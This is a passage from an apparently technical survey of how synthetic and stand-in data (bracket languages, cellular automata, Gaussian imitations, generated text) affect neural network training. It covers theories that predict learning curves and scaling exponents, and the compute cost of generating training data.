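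Trained only on web text, a model with 1 billion weights needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain loss. When it was trained on strings of brackets first, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. About 30 million bracket tokens replaced more than half a billion tokens of text. Beyond an optimal amount, additional bracket tokens made the model learn English less well afterwards. Training on random strings first did harm regardless of the amount.

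Hu and colleagues also made imitations of the bracket language that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but ignored its rule. All three worked less well than the real bracket language, and the single-symbol version was the worst. So an imitation can reproduce short-range statistics and still lack the property that makes the original useful for learning.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had similar success in *Procedural Pretraining* with data from simple tasks such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. After a brief first stage of training on this data, their models reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics otherwise needed.

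*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used moving patterns instead. Each example is a grid of 12 by 12 cells that changes step by step according to a small neural network with random weights. Every example uses a different network, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. The team discarded patterns that a standard compression program could shrink by half or more, because those were too regular. A first stage of training on 164 million tokens of these patterns lowered perplexity on later text by up to 6% in the main experiments, and models with 3 billion weights reached the same result as without this stage using up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. It also worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

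Most of these experiments were small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment with up to 7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text. A model with 3 billion weights that started with brackets averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while one that didn't averaged 62.0% after 84 billion, so starting with brackets gave a similar score with about a quarter fewer tokens. With 7 billion weights, the average gain shrank from 1.3 points to 0.6, though those models had less text for their size.

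### Which skills carry over

Hu and colleagues thought that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar, because sentences also have nested parts. They found that the attention heads (components that look back at earlier tokens) that were important for brackets were still important for English. But in Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger study, grammar scores improved reliably in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text, while scores on repeating a list from earlier in the passage improved in all 12. Models therefore seem to carry over the skill of finding and reusing something specific from much earlier in the text. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads suited to finding earlier repeats as models with random weights.

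Researchers have reached different conclusions about which tasks help and where the useful learning is stored. Removing duplicates was a useful first task for Jiang and colleagues, but it lowered Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task only requires a record of which tokens have appeared, not where. This doesn't explain why it helped Jiang and colleagues, who used smaller models and different settings. For ordinary text, Jiang and colleagues found that the layers between the attention layers were the most useful to keep, but Lee and colleagues did better when they reset those layers.

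A model trained on rule-generated data still has to learn facts, vocabulary and conventions from text. Both Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues reset the numbers that represent each token before training on text, because a patch of coloured cells has no English equivalent. The automata produce a few common tokens and many rare ones, much as language does, but a model can't learn from them that "the" is common or how people end a letter. Lee and colleagues hope that models could one day learn mostly from rules and then acquire meaning from a small collection of text. However, their largest model still trained on 98 billion tokens of text, and they leave open whether automata could replace that text.

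A model can gain abilities that its test loss doesn't reflect. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This stage added about 1% to the training tokens and raised scores on multi-step reasoning questions by up to 3.9 points, though the loss on text was no better. Training models to track a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, led to a similar loss on text but worse answers than having no first stage.

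Such tasks can help a researcher predict experiments by isolating one computation and showing which architectures learn it quickly. But these language experiments all used transformers, so they provide no evidence that architectures rank in the same order on rule-made data as on text.

### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings, usually video, to predict what will happen next, often in response to an action. A robot can practise inside it as it would inside a simulator, though nobody wrote the rules of motion by hand. This makes it hard to draw a sharp division between simulators and generators. Simulators can also depend on real data, because engineers often adjust a simulator's friction or mass to match measurements of a real robot.

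Asking which parts of a system were estimated from data is more useful than asking whether it contains a neural network. Lee and colleagues' automata and Baradad and colleagues' untrained generators are neural networks, but their weights are random, so there is no sample they could fail to match. The parts that people wrote from established knowledge, such as perspective or the conservation of momentum, also hold in situations that nobody recorded. The estimated parts have the limits of any fitted generator, so if no recording shows a cyclist carrying a ladder, the model may get the cyclist's movement wrong.

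Such a model also has the simulator's problem with proportions, because someone must choose the starting scenes and the actions. Using recorded scenes solves this only as far as the recordings are representative. Small errors also add up, because the model builds each prediction on the last. If each frame independently had a one in a thousand chance of introducing an impossible event, about half of all 30-second clips at 24 frames a second would contain at least one. Built-in physics could prevent some of these errors, such as a cup passing through a table, but it would not show how often people leave cups near the edge.

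## Predicting what networks learn from measured statistics

A list of measured statistics may be all that a researcher needs to predict the outcome of training, although a learner cannot train on the list itself as it can on rewritten web pages, generated photographs or simulated kitchens. Theorists can already make such predictions for some simple learners and, more tentatively, for one property of language models.

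### Why mean and covariance can be enough

The mean of a set of pictures is the average brightness of each pixel. The covariance measures how strongly the brightness of each pair of pixels varies together. These two statistics determine a Gaussian distribution, but pictures drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of photographs look like coloured fog.

For one kind of learner, the fog is as good as the photographs. Take a predictor that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. Its average squared error is

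E[(y − w·x)²] = E[y²] − 2 w·E[yx] + w·Σw

where y is the right answer and Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance (for inputs with a mean of zero). Each average on the right involves a product of only two quantities. If two data sets agree on those averages, the predictor has the same error on both, whatever else distinguishes them.

The weights also matter because they come from a training sample. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the sample plus a penalty on large weights. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) explains that the training and test errors of ridge regression depend only on the covariance of the sample, the covariance of the full distribution and how the inputs vary with the labels. When there are many examples and many inputs, these quantities behave in nearly the same way for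 a broad class of distributions.

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to small neural networks in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*. Each neuron in a network's first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs,

λ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N) / √N

If there are many weakly correlated inputs, this sum approximately follows a bell curve even when the individual inputs don't, for the same reason that the total of many dice rolls does. The rest of the network depends on the inputs only through these sums. To calculate its test error, a theorist can therefore replace the real inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. This is called Gaussian equivalence. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) calls it "performance universality"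 when the replacement leaves the error unchanged.

Goldt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the sums are nearly Gaussian for inputs from a single-layer generator, and conjectured that the same holds for deep generators. Their equations accurately predicted the test error of two-layer networks during training on pictures from deep generators, which had themselves been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. However, the two-layer networks had only a few hidden neurons, and another small network computed the labels from the generator's random inputs rather than from what the pictures showed.

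Loureiro and colleagues tested the Gaussian formula on real images and labels, using ridge regression to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured learning curves, including a temporary rise in error around the point where the learner has just enough weights to fit every training example exactly.

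The formula used covariances estimated from all 70,000 images in each collection, and its predictions became less accurate as the training sample approached that size. It treats the collection as if it contained every possible image, so it predicts no error for a learner that fits the whole collection, whereas a real learner would still make some errors on new images. The formula can therefore predict what a learner would gain from part of a collection, but it becomes unreliable once the training sample includes most of the collection, which is when a researcher would want to know whether to collect more.

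### Where the equivalence breaks

Squared error is a special case because it depends only on means and variances. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score, and let m be that score multiplied by the correct label, which is +1 or −1. The squared error is the average of (1 − m)², so if m has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the squared error is 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. But the share of wrong answers depends on the shape, because the classifier is wrong whenever m is negative. With the same mean and standard deviation, it is wrong about 16% of the time if m follows a normal distribution, and never wrong if m follows an exponential distribution, which has no negative values.

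Loureiro and colleagues encountered this problem with the clothing images, where the formula that had predicted the squared error well clearly failed to predict the share of wrong answers. It also failed for logistic regression, a standard classification method, when used to tell animals from other things in grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs.

Yet the same theory worked well for logistic regression on pictures from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. In this case, the generated data fit the theory's assumptions better than the natural data did. The generator may not be the only reason, because the generated pictures also had different labels, which came from a network. Someone who had tested the theory only on generated pictures would have wrongly trusted it on photographs.

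### Learning curves for kernel regression

Kernel regression can learn much more complicated patterns than a weighted sum of pixels. It predicts the label of a new picture by combining the labels of the training pictures, with weights that depend on a fixed formula for similarity called the kernel. Theorists study it partly because some extremely wide neural networks behave exactly this way.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, predicted its learning curves from two measurements, the covariance of the pictures and a breakdown of the target into simple patterns. They start by finding the independent directions in which the pictures vary, such as overall brightness or the contrast between top and bottom. Let vᵢ be the variance along direction i. Each pattern is a polynomial in these directions, in which direction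 i appears to the power aᵢ. The kernel's eigenvalue for the pattern, which measures how readily kernel regression learns it, is approximately

λ = c_k × v₁^a₁ × v₂^a₂ × v₃^a₃ × …, where k = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

The formula multiplies the variances of the directions a pattern uses, counting each direction as many times as the pattern uses it. It then multiplies the result by a number c_k that depends on the kernel and the pattern's total degree.

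Suppose the first direction has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.1, and that c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0.1. A straight-line trend has an eigenvalue of 1 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. A curved pattern along the first direction also has an eigenvalue of 0.1, so it is as easy to learn as the straight-line trend along the second direction. A pattern that combines the two directions has an eigenvalue of 0.01.

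Formulas from earlier research then convert the eigenvalues into a learning curve. After n examples, and with no penalty on large weights, kernel regression has learned a share λ/(λ + κ) of each pattern, where κ is the number that makes all the shares add up to n:

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) = n

If the four patterns above were the only ones, two examples would give κ = 0.1, and the shares would be 91%, 50%, 50% and 9%. The formula is accurate only for much larger numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. More examples lower κ, which allows the learner to learn harder patterns. The test error depends on how much of the target consists of patterns the learner has not yet fully learned.

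Karkada and colleagues need labelled examples to find out what the target consists of. In real pictures the patterns overlap slightly, so a simple calculation of each one's contribution counts some contributions twice. The calculation would work if the data were exactly Gaussian, because the patterns would not overlap. For real pictures, the team removes the overlap one pattern at a time.

The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones for several kernels. The images came from ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-5m, which Nakkiran and colleagues sampled from a generator. Some targets were artificial polynomials, and others were simple binary versions of the real tasks.

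Karkada and colleagues also found that the eigenvalue formula fails when the kernel is so narrow that c_k doesn't fall quickly enough with the degree k. For some kernels, it also fails when the data vary in only a few directions. The formula also requires data that are close enough to Gaussian. It became less accurate as the team moved from CIFAR to house numbers, then handwritten digits, then tabular data, because the individual measurements in simpler data are less Gaussian. Testing the formula on simple data first, as researchers often do, would have understated its accuracy on more complex data.

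These results only partly apply to real networks. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on artificial polynomial targets and found that the training time for each target was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. A target with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long to learn. This relationship predicts the order in which a network learns patterns, but not its learning curve on a real task. A kernel's measure of similarity is fixed, whereas a deep network learns features from the data. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that this difference limits how useful kernel theories are for understanding language models.

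### Simple statistics first

The mean and covariance of the data are enough to predict the beginning of a deep network's training. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs and on three imitations of them, starting from the same weights each time and always testing on photographs. The first imitation was the coloured fog, which matched the mean and covariance of each category. The second came from an older type of generator, one for each category, and the third was CIFAR-5m.

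| Training pictures | Steps for which accuracy matched training on photographs |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, with the right mean and covariance | about 50 |
| Older generators | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | about 2,000 |

Even 2,000 steps are only about five passes over the 50,000 photographs, while the team's standard training run was 200 passes. The general pattern held for other convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

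Refinetti and colleagues explained the order of learning mathematically for a single neuron that has to separate points in two rectangles. The neuron's weights first line up with the difference between the two classes' means, then adjust for the covariance within each class. They respond only later to statistics that involve four inputs at a time, which distinguish a rectangle from an oval with the same mean and covariance.

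How well synthetic data replaces natural data can depend on the network. In the long run, a simple two-layer network did better on photographs after training on synthetic images that matched the photographs' means and covariances exactly than after training on the older generators' pictures. The order was reversed for LeNet, a small convolutional network, so no single ranking of the synthetic datasets by fidelity could have predicted both results. The two-layer network apparently benefited more from exact means and covariances than from the additional detail in the generated pictures.

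In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real pictures and testing them on edited ones. One edit gave pictures from one category the mean and covariance of another while changing them as little as possible. A bird edited to have the statistics of trucks still looks like a bird to a person, but a network that relies only on mean and covariance should classify it as a truck.

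Belrose and colleagues found that, early in training, networks often assigned pictures edited to carry another category's statistics to that category. After about 1,000 of 65,536 steps, ConvNeXt networks did this for more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later in training, the figure often fell below 10%. The team also tested networks on pictures made only from low-order statistics. For some data sets, networks in the first stages of training recognised pictures with independently chosen pixels better than real ones.

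The same order appears in language models. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer runs are the text equivalents of means, covariances and higher-order statistics. They generated nonsense text from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs and tested checkpoints of the Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on it. The models predicted the nonsense best after 64 to 256 training steps, then got worse until about step 1,000 as they learned more about real text. They later improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer an unfamiliar text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

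This supports the idea that a few statistics determine what a network learns, but only for a short time. The natural next step would be to add third-order statistics, then fourth-order ones, until the prediction covers the whole of training. However, a distribution's cumulants, which describe its shape order by order, either stop at the second order or continue through infinitely many orders, so no distribution can have chosen third-order statistics and nothing beyond them. Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use trained generators for their better imitations, which brings back all the problems of generators.

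The other obstacle is the number of statistics. Belrose and colleagues' largest pictures are 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers each, so the covariance has about 150 million entries. A table of third-order statistics would have nearly two trillion, or about 300 billion if we count each combination of three numbers once. Even the smaller table would be more than 100 times as large as the data set, whose 200,000 pictures contain about 2.5 billion numbers.

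A network probably uses only a small part of this table. Refinetti and colleagues note that the networks trained on the older generators' pictures and on CIFAR-5m performed alike for longer than expected if every third-order statistic mattered. But nobody knows which part matters, so researchers can't yet measure that part alone.

### From correlations in text to a scaling exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues take a less ambitious approach and predict a single number, the scaling exponent for training data. They calculate it from two statistics of text, without fitting anything to the learning curve. Their argument has four steps.

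The first concerns how strongly tokens at different distances depend on each other. For every pair of tokens a and b, they compare how often b occurs n places after a with how often it would if the two were independent:

C(n) = Pr(a, then b after n places) − Pr(a) × Pr(b)

These differences form a large table for each distance n, and the size of the table's strongest pattern falls roughly as n^(−β).

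The second step is to ask how far back a model can find useful information. With D training tokens, chance alone causes errors of about 1/√D in these frequencies. A correlation that is weaker than this is invisible. The longest usable context n* is therefore the distance at which the two are equal:

n*^(−β) ≈ 1/√D, so n* ≈ D^(1/(2β))

The third step is to find out how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the remaining uncertainty about the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens and uses them perfectly. It falls towards a limit H_∞ roughly as

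H_n − H_∞ ≈ n^(−γ)

Finally, put the longest usable context into this formula. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is about H_n*, and

test loss − H_∞ ≈ (D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

The scaling exponent is γ/(2β). More data helps because it reveals weaker correlations, which lets the model use more distant words.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics on TinyStories, the machine-written children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, but measuring γ requires trained language models.

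| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of uncertainty, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the usable context about 3.7 times as long, and each doubling of the context should reduce the avoidable uncertainty by about 20%.

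The team then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from each collection. The slopes of the learning curves were consistent with the predictions for both. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. When the team rescaled these curves using β and γ, they nearly coincided. This is a stricter test than the slope alone, because many theories could predict one slope correctly.

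With the team's largest data sets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or about a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism determines their learning curves. On WikiText, correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. The team used only the first rate, so a much larger experiment might need a different β.

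The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If the avoidable error on that context falls only as D^(−δ), the exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that it held. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, so a researcher with a new architecture would have to train it to find out whether the formula applies.

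Even where the formula holds, it gives only the slope of the learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponent and differ in how high their curves lie. If a new algorithm reached every loss with half the data the old one needs, it would be a major advance, but both curves would have the same slope, so we could not detect the improvement from γ and β. This is the formula's most serious limitation for the automated researcher, who mostly wants to know which of two algorithms is better.

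### Children's stories and Wikipedia

The formula can still show the error from using one kind of text to make forecasts about another. If the reducible loss, the part above H_∞, falls as D^(−α), then halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is about 42 times as much for TinyStories (α = 0.185) and about 136 times as much for WikiText (α = 0.141). A researcher who studied only the machine-written TinyStories would expect 42 times as much Wikipedia text to halve the reducible loss, but that much text would reduce it by only about 41%.

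These figures are rough. One standard error in either direction gives a range of 33 to 56 times for TinyStories and about 65 to 390 times for WikiText. The two exponents are only about 1.6 standard errors apart, so on their own they are weak evidence of a difference. The values of γ, 0.325 and 0.265, are more than three standard errors apart, so additional context clearly reduces uncertainty faster in the stories than in the articles. The measurements of β are too imprecise to tell the two collections apart.

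TinyStories tested how small a language model could be and still produce coherent English, which was a good reason to keep its language simple rather than imitate Wikipedia. The comparison with Wikipedia also can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the difference between children's stories and an encyclopaedia. Measuring γ on stories that people wrote for small children would help. The comparison does show that fluent, grammatical text can have the wrong scaling exponent for a forecast, and that a reader would probably not notice.

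### Power laws from data without power laws

Cagnetta and colleagues trace the power law in the learning curve to power laws in the text. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power-law learning curves for data without power laws. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks along the links. In these walks, correlations fade exponentially, which is faster than any power law, and no points are vastly more common than others. The reducible loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75.

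This can happen because the task amounts to learning a large table of probabilities. A program that simply counted how often the walker took each link would have an expected loss of

E + B/D

plus much smaller terms, since random errors in frequencies shrink as 1/√D and the loss depends on their squares. This is already a power law, with an exponent of 1, and it comes from the statistics of counting.

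The random walk result shows that a power-law learning curve is not, by itself, evidence for Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation. It does not refute their theory, because the walker's next move depends only on its current position. A longer context therefore does not help predict it, and the mechanism they describe cannot operate. In their terms, only δ is left.

Barkeshli and colleagues disagree more directly with Cagnetta and colleagues about language. They trained transformers on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text came from a model based only on how often each token follows another in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. More complex text came from transformers with one or two layers. The exponent describing how loss falls with more data was 0.55, 0.47 and 0.46 for these three kinds of text, respectively, and about 0.5 for natural text. The exponent therefore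 hardly depended on the text, whereas in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory it should.

The two teams may be measuring different things. Barkeshli and colleagues include a floor, or irreducible loss, when they fit each learning curve, and warn that leaving it out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted their power laws without subtracting a floor. Suppose the loss starts at 6, half of it irreducible, and the rest falls with an exponent of 0.5. With four times as much data the loss is 4.5, and with 16 times as much it is 3.75. Ignoring the floor would give an exponent of 0.21 from the first two losses and 0.13 from the last two, close to the values for TinyStories and WikiText.

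If the true exponent for reducible loss is 0.5, halving that loss takes only four times as much data, and the figures of 42 and 136 are far too high. The comparison is not exact, because Barkeshli and colleagues keep model size fixed, so their floor includes errors that a larger model would avoid. Fitting the same learning curves with both methods would help settle the question. Until then, the two figures are better evidence that the collections differ than of how much data either would need.

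Barkeshli and colleagues' results also show that a stand-in can match natural data on one exponent but not on another. With the same settings, the exponent for transformer size was 0.98 on text from the simplest model and about 0.5 on natural text. A researcher who used the simple text would have forecast the benefit of more data well, but would have expected doubling the transformer's size to halve the reducible loss. On natural text, halving it would take a transformer about four times as large.

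Rare cases were a problem even for this crude model of text. The 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu contained about 130 million different pairs of tokens. To keep the experiment manageable, the team removed every pair that occurred five times or fewer before training, which left about 33 million, or a quarter of the total.

### Finding out which statistics matter

Predicting whether a network will acquire an ability requires knowing which statistics that ability depends on. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* linked in-context learning to burstiness, and its experiments show that identifying such statistics can take a lot of work.

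The researchers trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth that the network had to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times. During training each class always had the same label, so a network could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. To test for in-context learning, the researchers used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which made memorised labels useless.

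They then varied one property at a time. In-context learning improved when a larger share of sequences was bursty, when there were more classes (from 100 to 1,600 to 12,800), and when the same character could have different labels in different sequences. The researchers were surprised that more variation in how people had drawn each character also helped. This variation made memorising harder, which pushed the networks towards using the context.

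In most of these experiments, the networks either memorised labels or learned from context, but not both. They did both only when the researchers made some classes much more common than others, following Zipf's law. The networks learned only from context when all classes were equally common, but a very uneven mix made them memorise the common classes and lose the ability to learn from context. They did both well when the exponent of Zipf's law was about 1, as it is in natural languages, though the researchers caution that the best exponent may depend on how the network is trained. Synthetic data with the wrong exponent could therefore teach a network a different ability than natural data would.

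The researchers chose these properties because they knew that language has them and that large language models can learn in context. They still needed dozens of training runs to find out which properties mattered and in what combination. They could not have worked this out from the covariance of the pictures or from the two decay rates in Cagnetta and colleagues' formula. Someone who had never seen in-context learning would have had no reason to measure burstiness.

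Handwritten characters are themselves a stand-in for language here, and they are useful because the researchers could change one statistic and leave the others alone. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) takes a similar approach to higher-order statistics, using artificial data designed with a controllable departure from a Gaussian. Such data can help researchers discover which statistics to measure, but this requires experiments, which the list of statistics was supposed to replace.

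The table sets out which statistics each kind of prediction needs, as far as anyone knows.

| Quantity to predict | Statistics needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of ridge regression | Covariance of the inputs, and how they vary with the labels | Close match on digits and clothing (Loureiro and colleagues) |
| Share of wrong answers from simple classifiers | More than mean and covariance | Gaussian formula fails on real images but works on some generated ones (Loureiro and colleagues) |
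| Learning curve of kernel regression | Covariance, and a breakdown of the target into polynomials | Close match on complex images, worse on simple data (Karkada and colleagues) |
| Accuracy of a deep image classifier early in training | Mean and covariance of each category | Match for about 50 steps on CIFAR-10 (Refinetti and colleagues) |
| Accuracy of a deep image classifier after full training | Higher-order statistics, not yet identified | Networks stop relying on mean and covariance alone (Belrose and colleagues) |
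| Scaling exponent of a language model for data | Decay of correlations and of uncertainty | Match for small models on two collections (Cagnetta and colleagues); about 0.5 for several kinds of text with a different method (Barkeshli and colleagues) |
| Whether a transformer learns in context | Burstiness, number of rare classes, exponent of Zipf's law and others | Found by experiment on handwritten characters (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*) |
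| Which of two deep architectures will have the lower loss | Unknown | No formula among those above predicts it |

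## What a stand-in costs, and whether it saves experiments

No known formula predicts which of two deep architectures will have the lower loss, so a researcher who wants to know has to train both. Training them on generated text takes as many operations as training them on the same amount of natural text, and generating the text takes additional compute. Since the sceptic's argument was about a shortage of compute, a model of the world's data addresses it only if the training runs it makes unnecessary would have used at least as much compute as the model itself requires.

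### Operations per token

In a typical language model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Generating a token therefore takes about 2 operations per weight of the generator. Training on a token takes about 6 per weight of the new model: 2 to make the prediction, and about 4 to work backwards through the network and calculate the gradient. If a generator with G weights supplies all the text for a model with N weights, and k experiments share that text, then for each experiment

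generation cost / training cost = 2G / (6Nk) = G / (3Nk)

Training a model with 1 billion weights takes 6 billion operations per token. Generating each token with a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 billion, so producing the data for a single experiment takes about 2.3 times as much compute as the training. With a 70-billion-weight generator, the ratio is about 23. The table gives the total compute per experiment, relative to training on existing natural text.

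| Generator's weights | Text for 1 experiment | Text for 10 experiments | Text for 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1.57 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 7 billion | 3.33 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| 70 billion | 24.3 | 3.33 | 1.23 |

Sharing generated text between experiments means each one needs little new generation, but it can't bring the total below 1. It also makes the generator's output a fixed collection, like a download of the web, so there is no longer an endless supply of fresh examples. Researchers can share text between experiments that vary the algorithm, but they have to generate new text to test a new generator or prompt.

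These totals leave out the compute needed to train the generator. Training one with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations, as much as 700 experiments that each train a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. Researchers who use a public generator can skip this step. But the proposal requires a much better model of the data than anyone has published, so somebody would have to train it.

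A stand-in can still save compute if models learn faster from it. Kang and colleagues found speed-ups of at least fivefold for mixtures with one third rephrased text. At fivefold, training takes 0.2 of the original compute, and generating the rephrased third with a 7-billion-weight generator adds about 0.16. The total is 0.36, even if the text is used for only one experiment. This helps someone who wants a good model, but not someone who wants to know what a new algorithm would learn from web text, because the faster run uses different data.

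### Hours on real chips

Niklaus and colleagues compare how many hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs it took to generate several public collections. FinePhrase took about 14,700 GPU-hours for 486 billion tokens, with a generator of 1.7 billion weights. REWIRE, an earlier collection of rewritten web pages, took roughly 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens, with a generator of 70 billion weights. REWIRE took about 30 times as much GPU time per token, although FinePhrase was the better training material.

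Operation counts understate how much chip time generation takes. FinePhrase's generator produced about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100 chip, which works out to about 31 trillion useful operations per second, or about 3% of the chip's peak of 990 trillion. Training can reach around 40%. A generator has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory, while a network in training processes all the tokens of a passage at once.

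The team's standard experiment trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half of them generated. At 40% of peak speed, this training would take about 4.4 days on one chip. In the fastest case, generating the text took 8 GPU-days, nearly twice as long as the training, although it should have taken only about a quarter as long as the training, judging by the operation count. In the slowest case, generation took more than 15 GPU-months, about 100 times as long as the training, because a generator with 27 billion weights had to plan each rewrite before writing it. The GPU-hours that went into FinePhrase would have been enough for about 140 such training runs on natural text, and those that went into REWIRE would have been enough for about 3,300.

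Niklaus and colleagues recommend small generators. Even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion weights, replacing a 1-billion-weight generator with one of 12 billion raised the average benchmark score only from 16.85 to 17.06. But this advice is for training good models. A researcher who wants to predict what a model would learn from web text needs a generator with realistic rare cases and proportions, and a small generator is probably worse at both.

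### Paying for the statistics

Researchers could avoid these costs by calculating a result from measured statistics, if they could measure the statistics without training anything. Cagnetta and colleagues could do this for only one of the two numbers in their formula for the scaling exponent. They got β by counting pairs of tokens, but γ, which describes how quickly uncertainty falls as context grows, depends on longer sequences. Their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million different pairs and about 550 billion different triples, so most longer sequences never occur in any collection of text, and counting can't measure their frequencies.

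They therefore trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text and recorded each model's loss at every context length. With enough text, the losses for short contexts stopped changing, and they fitted γ to that part of the curve. Most of the models had about 98 million weights, but for Wikipedia they also tried models with up to 600 million.

γ describes how one model's loss varies with context, while the scaling exponent describes how loss varies between models trained on different amounts of data, so the logic isn't circular. But the method doesn't save compute, because the team needed its largest training runs to calculate the slope of the curve leading up to them.

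Several transformer designs and Mamba gave consistent values of γ, so Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that one large, well-trained model is enough to estimate γ for a given collection. Researchers could then reuse that estimate for other architectures that make equally good use of context.

Ordinary scaling forecasts, which fit a curve to small runs and extend it, can save compute in the same way. If each run in a series takes a quarter of the compute of the next larger one, the whole series takes at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33 times the compute of its largest run. If the curve correctly predicts a run with 100 times the compute of that largest run, the forecast takes about 1.3% of the compute of the run it predicts. Researchers can also use one curve for many planned runs.

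A new kind of data needs new measurements, and these can take a lot of text. On Wikipedia, the losses had clearly settled for only the first few context lengths, so Cagnetta and colleagues based their main estimate of γ on three points. Forecasts can also become less accurate as the amount of data grows. For children's stories, they predicted an exponent between 0.172 and 0.198. The first five points of the measured learning curve gave 0.177 to 0.195, but the first twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175. The team expects the formula to fail as the usable context approaches the longest context a model can read, which may explain the lower exponent. Extrapolating from the early points would have overestimated the benefit of more data.

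Small runs can't predict behaviour that appears only at scale, because if none of them shows any sign of an ability, there is no curve to extend. The result of a comparison can also reverse as the data grow, as it did between deeper and shallower models in Dohmatob and colleagues' experiment on generated stories.

### Learning from published results

A rival approach predicts the results of new experiments from the results of old ones, without modelling the data. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes how to train a system that chooses the better of two research ideas. The team extracted pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, using only ideas compared in the same paper. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a search tool that found and summarised related papers from before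 June 2024. Each test pair included at least one idea published after that date.

The system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time, and o3, a leading model at the time, did little better. The system's accuracy was similar when the older idea had won, which suggests it wasn't just choosing the newer idea. That shortcut could have worked on many pairs because researchers usually publish methods that beat older ones.

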